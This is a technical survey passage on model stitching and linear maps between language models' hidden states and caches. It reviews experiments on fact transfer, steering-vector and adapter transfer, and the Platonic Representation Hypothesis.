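Csiszárik and colleagues also started task training from the least-squares stitch and tracked R² during training. R² fell while the hybrid's predictions improved. R² had to fall because least squares had already maximised it on the data used for the fit. The predictions improved because least squares does not account for which directions affect the target's decisions. Refitting cache maps to attention outputs or predictions helped for the same reason.

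The gap is larger when the stitch can pass only a few directions. In the earlier example of a head that uses only its low-variance coordinate, a one-direction stitch fitted by least squares would keep the high-variance coordinate, while task training would keep the one the head uses. In the experiments, task training beat least squares when both were limited to 4, 8 or 16 directions.

Fitting the stitch by least squares measures how much of the target's state the source's state predicts. Training it on the task tests whether any linear function of the source's state makes the target's upper layers give the right output, and the resulting state may be quite unlike anything the target normally produces. Csiszárik and colleagues demonstrated this by stitching a network to itself. They started from the identity map and trained the stitch to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below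 0.7, and accuracy hardly changed.

### What a cache map does differently

A stitch replaces the hidden state at one layer. The target's layers below that point don't run, and the layers above it compute their own keys and values from the mapped state. A cache map replaces the past tokens' keys and values at many layers, often all of them, while each new token still passes through the whole target. For a model with 8 key heads and 8 value heads in each of 32 layers, mapping each head separately takes 512 maps (32 × 8 × 2), while a stitch takes one.

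Errors therefore spread differently in a stitched network than with a mapped cache. An error in a stitched state passes through every layer above the stitch and can grow on the way. An error in a mapped cache entry doesn't change, because nothing recomputes the past tokens, but new tokens can pick up errors at every layer. The target also processes the question itself when it uses a mapped cache, whereas the upper layers of a stitched network receive only what has come through the stitch. A correct answer with a mapped cache is therefore evidence for the map only if the answer depends on the cached passage.

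Some of the sibling experiments in earlier sections stitched models together with the identity map. Zhou joined the early layers of pretrained models to the late layers of their instruction-tuned versions. DroidSpeak gives the target model the source model's input to a layer whenever the target restarts computation at that layer.

*On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* compared transferring caches with transferring hidden states, using trained connections from Qwen3-30B to Qwen3-4B, a smaller model in the same family. Qwen3-4B scored 84.60 on a set of mathematics problems by itself, 86.00 with transferred caches and 88.05 with transferred hidden states. Hidden states also worked better in every other combination tested. The connections were trained to raise the score, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of state a least-squares map would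 reconstruct better.

### Stitching networks that use different information

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that a stitch could reach high accuracy even when the source layer came much later in its network than the target layer. If a late layer can replace an early one, the stitch probably isn't reproducing the early layer's normal state. They suggested that such stitches produce different states that happen to give similar results.

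Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this doubt in a controlled experiment. They coloured the backgrounds of handwritten digits so that each digit always had its own colour. One network learned to classify by colour and another by shape, and a stitch between them worked at every layer they tried.

For example, suppose the target's upper layers output "3" when a number is positive and "8" when it is negative. The source produces +1 for red and −1 for green and ignores shape. If every 3 is red and every 8 is green, multiplying by 1 is a perfect stitch, even though the target detects shapes and the source detects colours.

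Smith and colleagues then removed any information the target might have recognised. The table shows their most extreme results.

| Source | Target | Best hybrid accuracy | Target on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour classifier, given images with no digits | Digit classifier | 100% | 99.0% |
| Random vectors grouped into clusters | ImageNet photograph classifier | 100% | 76.1% |
| Photograph classifier, ten classes | Birdsong classifier | 88.4% | 78.0% |

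In these cases, Smith and colleagues trained the stitch on the source's task. For example, the birdsong classifier's upper layers did not change, but the stitch mapped each class of photograph to a region that those layers classify as one species of bird. A linear map can send ten linearly independent points to any ten others, so it can do this for any ten tight clusters. When they spread the random clusters out, accuracy fell. Stitching random clusters into the lowest layers of the photograph classifier also failed.

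The objection is weaker for ordinary text. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens in widely varying contexts, and a map with 4,096 inputs can freely place only about 4,096 independent points. But a multiple-choice test is much more like the digit experiment, because it has only four possible answers. A stitch fitted on similar questions needs to place only four clusters correctly.

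### Making the test stricter

One reply is to restrict the map, but requiring it to be linear isn't enough, because the stitches in these experiments were already linear. Requiring a rotation is stricter, because a rotation preserves distances and can only match clusters that already have the right spacing. But random clusters in a high-dimensional space are all about the same distance apart, so a rotation might still match them to a target whose clusters are evenly spaced.

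Another reply is to fit the stitch without the task loss. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that stitches trained on the task can make a layer appear more similar to a different layer than to itself. The paper attributes this to hidden states far outside the target's normal range. Direct matching, which fits the stitch to reproduce the target's own hidden states, avoided the problem whenever a good match existed. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* argues that direct matching is too strict, because it penalises errors that make no difference to the later layers. As a compromise, it trains the stitch to keep activations in the target's later layers, up to and including the last hidden layer, close to what they normally are.

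But direct matching doesn't fully answer the objection. In the coloured-digit data, suppose that 80% of the variance in the target's state is between digits and 20% is between different drawings of the same digit. A least-squares map from the colour classifier sends each colour to the average state for its digit, which gives an R² of 0.80 even though the classifier encodes nothing about shape.

The failure appears when the test inputs separate the two cues. If the colours are random, the map predicts the average state of an unrelated digit. The squared error is then 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.8 times the variance, which gives an R² of −0.80. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* makes the related point that ordinary stitching does not detect invariances, the changes in an input that a network ignores. For language models, the mismatched-token control that uses the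 same word in different passages serves a similar purpose.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes using an untrained source model as a control here too, to measure how much the stitch has learned by itself. It also shows that kernel alignment, the quantity from which CKA derives, can bound the error after stitching. Good alignment can therefore guarantee a good stitch under the theory's conditions, though models can stitch well without being well aligned.

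### Why final states align

Two language models with similar predictions should have linearly related final hidden states, however they arrived at those predictions. Let h and g be the final states of the source and target, and let uᵢ and vᵢ be the vectors that their output matrices assign to token i. If both models give every token the same probability, then for any token i and a fixed reference token 0,

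h · (uᵢ − u₀) = log(pᵢ/p₀) = g · (vᵢ − v₀)

If we take as many tokens as g has entries and put the differences into the columns of two matrices, U and V, then hU = gV, so g = hUV⁻¹ if V is invertible. The same matrix, UV⁻¹, converts every final state. Real models agree only approximately, so the relation is approximate for them.

In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fitted a ridge map from one model's final hidden states to another's, using 4,000 examples. They then generated text by passing the mapped states through the second model's output head, the matrix that converts states into token scores. They matched tokens by where each one ended in the text, so the models could have different tokenizers. The table shows results on 100 MMLU questions. Most of these models were trained separately, and none of the pairs are siblings.

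| Source | Target | Source alone | Target alone | Source through target's head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | 70% | 58% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | 58% | 70% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | 58% | 42% | 58% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 7B | 42% | 70% | 28% |

The hybrid's score follows the source model's. Qwen scored 68% through Llama's head, 10 points above Llama's own score, because Qwen's layers had computed the answer and Llama's head only converted it into words. When the source was weak and the target was strong, the score fell towards the 25% expected from guessing.

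Generating open-ended text was harder. Among 34 pairs of models, every source with fewer than 4 billion parameters gave poor results. For larger pairs, text quality correlated at 0.90 with the share of tokens that matched when both tokenizers split the same text. Good pairs matched on at least 67% of tokens, and failed pairs on 24% or less. Human judges rated the good hybrids 3.0 out of 5 on average, good models on their own 4.5, and the failed hybrids 1.1.

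Gorbett and Jana also tested earlier layers of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. Accuracy was 0% at a quarter, half and three quarters of the models' depth, and rose only at the last one or two layers. They conclude that linear compatibility is a property of the output space and is not evidence of shared reasoning. The conclusion about the final layers fits the algebra above, but the test is weak evidence about the middle layers. They describe decoding each mapped state through the target's output head, but don't mention running the target's remaining layers, which a proper stitch requires. If they skipped those layers, the target's own middle-layer states would probably have failed the test too.

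Maps fitted on unrelated text gave uneven results. In a separate test with embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, Gorbett and Jana fitted maps on Wikipedia and film reviews. Accuracy at classifying news articles was 71 to 86%, compared with about 92% for a classifier using the target's own vectors. On DBpedia, which contains encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, accuracy was 54 to 80%, compared with 99%.

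### Moving a fact between separately trained models

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Key*, ran the target's remaining layers and got a very different result in the middle of the network. They used 12 base models from eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. In their example, the target processes "The capital of Germany is" and would normally answer "Berlin". They take the source's hidden state at "France", map it, and substitute it for the target's state at "Germany". The transfer succeeds if the target answers "Paris".

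The map has only a rotation, one overall scale and the two models' average states:

ĝ = μ_g + s(h − μ_h)R

R is the Procrustes rotation, and s matches the overall spread of the two sets of states. Cheng and colleagues computed both from fewer than 5,000 facts that both models already answered correctly, and chose the layers using separate validation facts. Across 20 model pairs, the median success rate was 41% (range 34 to 46%). Replacing the target's state for Germany with its own state for France succeeded 55% of the time, so the mapped state did about three quarters as well. Random and shuffled rotations succeeded at most 2.2% of the time.

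The rotation transferred only the identity of the country, France, and the target model retrieved its capital, Paris, from its own weights. The experiment therefore shows that the models represent thousands of subjects in similar arrangements, but it provides less evidence about how they process a long passage.

More flexible maps rarely helped. Ridge regression was significantly better than the rotation for one pair and worse for 11, and a small neural network did no better than unscaled ridge. After Cheng and colleagues rescaled ridge's output, it was better for four pairs and worse for three, so most of its disadvantage came from predictions that were too small, a normal effect of regression when the fit is imperfect. The true relation between the models may still be more complex than a rotation, because with so few facts and thousands of coordinates, a general linear map can overfit much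 more easily than a rotation.

Seven of the pairs had Llama 3.1 8B as the target, which allows a rough test of whether it matters that the models are related. One source, Llama 3.2 3B, was initialized with pruned weights from the target. The last column is the success rate divided by the rate for the target's own state on the same facts.

| Source | Mapped state | Target's own state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
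| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 53% | 85% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 44% | 54% | 81% |
| GLM-4 9B | 46% | 57% | 81% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41% | 51% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 40% | 51% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 35% | 50% | 70% |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 38% | 57% | 67% |

The related model ranks first, but only slightly ahead of models from other developers, so much of what a linear map can align evidently doesn't depend on shared weights.

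Two further results suggest that the models share a structure with fewer dimensions than the models themselves have. Mapping from model A to model B and then from B to C kept a median of 99% of the success of mapping directly from A to C. Restricting each model to its 256 main directions kept 74% of the success. The mapped states also helped the target models answer 18% of the questions whose answers they had stored but failed to recall on their own.

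### Transferring features and interventions

A linear map between hidden states can also carry over tools that researchers built for the source. A steering vector is a direction that they add to a hidden state to change a model's behaviour. If h is the source's state and hW + b is the mapped one, adding v to the source's state gives

(h + v)W + b = (hW + b) + vW

so the corresponding steering vector for the target is vW. The offset b plays no part.

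Chen, Merullo and colleagues applied this idea in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025). They used linear maps to align the hidden states of language models of different sizes and to transfer features, which are directions with an identifiable meaning, between them. As Gorbett and Jana describe it, the main aim was to save computation by reusing features learned on one model instead of learning them again on another. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) similarly moved steering vectors for eleven concepts between models.

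In *Command-V*, Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) transferred whole adapters, which are small trained components that change a model's hidden states as it runs, from one model to another. The method records both models' activations on a small set of prompts and fits linear converters in both directions between corresponding layers. With these converters, the target model can apply the source's adapter to its own states. The 2025 preprint gives the example of using an 8-billion-parameter model's adapter on a 3-billion-parameter model.

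Wang and colleagues report that transferring an adapter worked as well as fine-tuning the target directly in three cases: getting a model to refuse harmful requests more often, to refuse less often, and to reason step by step. The target could probably already do all three when prompted. A transferred adapter may only need to switch on a behaviour the model already has, much as a copied cache could make a parent model answer in German but not parse sentences in a new format. These results therefore don't show that the method can transfer a new skill.

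*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) is a rare comparison of sibling models and separately trained ones. It studied Pythia-70m, a very small language model, using sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a hidden state into a few active features and then rebuild it. If one model's autoencoder can rebuild another model's states, the two models probably have similar features in similar coordinates.

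| Pair of models | Variance explained without a rotation | With a rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Early and final checkpoints of one model | −0.86 | 0.73 |
| Nine separately trained copies | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |

The two checkpoints count as siblings here, but direct transfer between them failed, so shared ancestry alone doesn't guarantee shared coordinates. The rotation worked at least as well between the separate copies as between the checkpoints. The early checkpoint came from step 3,000 of 143,000, so almost all the training happened between the two. A fine-tune usually starts from a finished base model and receives far less training, so this result doesn't contradict the successful copying of caches between DeepSeek siblings.

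### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) offer a general explanation for this agreement in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that different networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and that as vision and language models get larger, they measure distances between examples in more similar ways.

The transfer experiments strengthen one part of this claim, which earlier work supported mostly with similarity scores. *Plato's Key* shows that one model can sometimes use another's state in place of its own. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that a single rotation fitted on words also maps other directions from language models into vision models, including some trained without text. It also reports that the transferred directions change the vision models' outputs.

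Agreement between models trained on different languages is further evidence, because shared words can't explain much of it. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared five models of about a billion parameters, each trained mainly on a different language. CKA between their last layers averaged 0.71 on matching sentences and 0.18 on mismatched ones.

But the evidence for convergence as models improve is weaker. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the link between performance and similarity appears with only one measure, the number of nearest neighbours two models share. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also disputes that similarity rises with scale (see the previous section). The pairs in *Plato's Key* show no obvious trend either. Transfer from Gemma 2 27B to two of its targets had success rates of 35% and 39%,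 while transfer from Qwen2.5 1.5B to 7B reached 43%.

Some of the alignment may have little to do with meaning. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) found the highest alignment on natural sentences, but it was still 0.38 on lists of unconnected words and 0.31 on lists of invented words. Language models also learn from much the same web text, which could make their representations similar whether or not that text describes reality well.

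Smith and colleagues reject the hypothesis as an explanation of their own results, since random clusters contain no model of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds a philosophical objection, the disjunction problem. If a state occurs for horses and also for cows seen from far away, correlations can't show whether it represents horses or "horses or distant cows". This would still be true if the state occurred in two models for exactly the same inputs.

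### What a sibling comparison can add

A fitted map aligns even unrelated models well, so a good linear fit between siblings is poor evidence that they inherited anything from their base. Success without a map is better evidence of shared coordinates, as the direct-reuse experiments showed. *Plato's Key* supports this with its finding that random rotations almost never worked, which means a state in the wrong coordinates is close to useless.

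An identity stitch also avoids part of Smith and colleagues' objection, because it has no fitted weights and so can't redirect colours to the places where the target represents digits. But it can still succeed when siblings use different cues, if both cues were already present in the base model's states and fine-tuning changed only which one the upper layers use.

That possibility suggests a controlled experiment that only siblings allow. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of one base model on text in which two cues, such as topic and tone, usually agree. One copy would learn to classify by topic and the other by tone. They would then stitch the copies together at each layer with the identity, a rotation and a general linear map, and test each stitch on texts in which the cues disagree. Since the copies started out identical, any difference between them must come from the fine-tuning.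 The layer at which the identity stitch begins to fail would show where that difference starts to matter, and the other two maps would show whether a change of coordinates accounts for it.

As with R², the baseline would be a stitch to a separately trained model with the same architecture. If the siblings' linear stitch performed better, the difference would measure the information they share because of their common base model.
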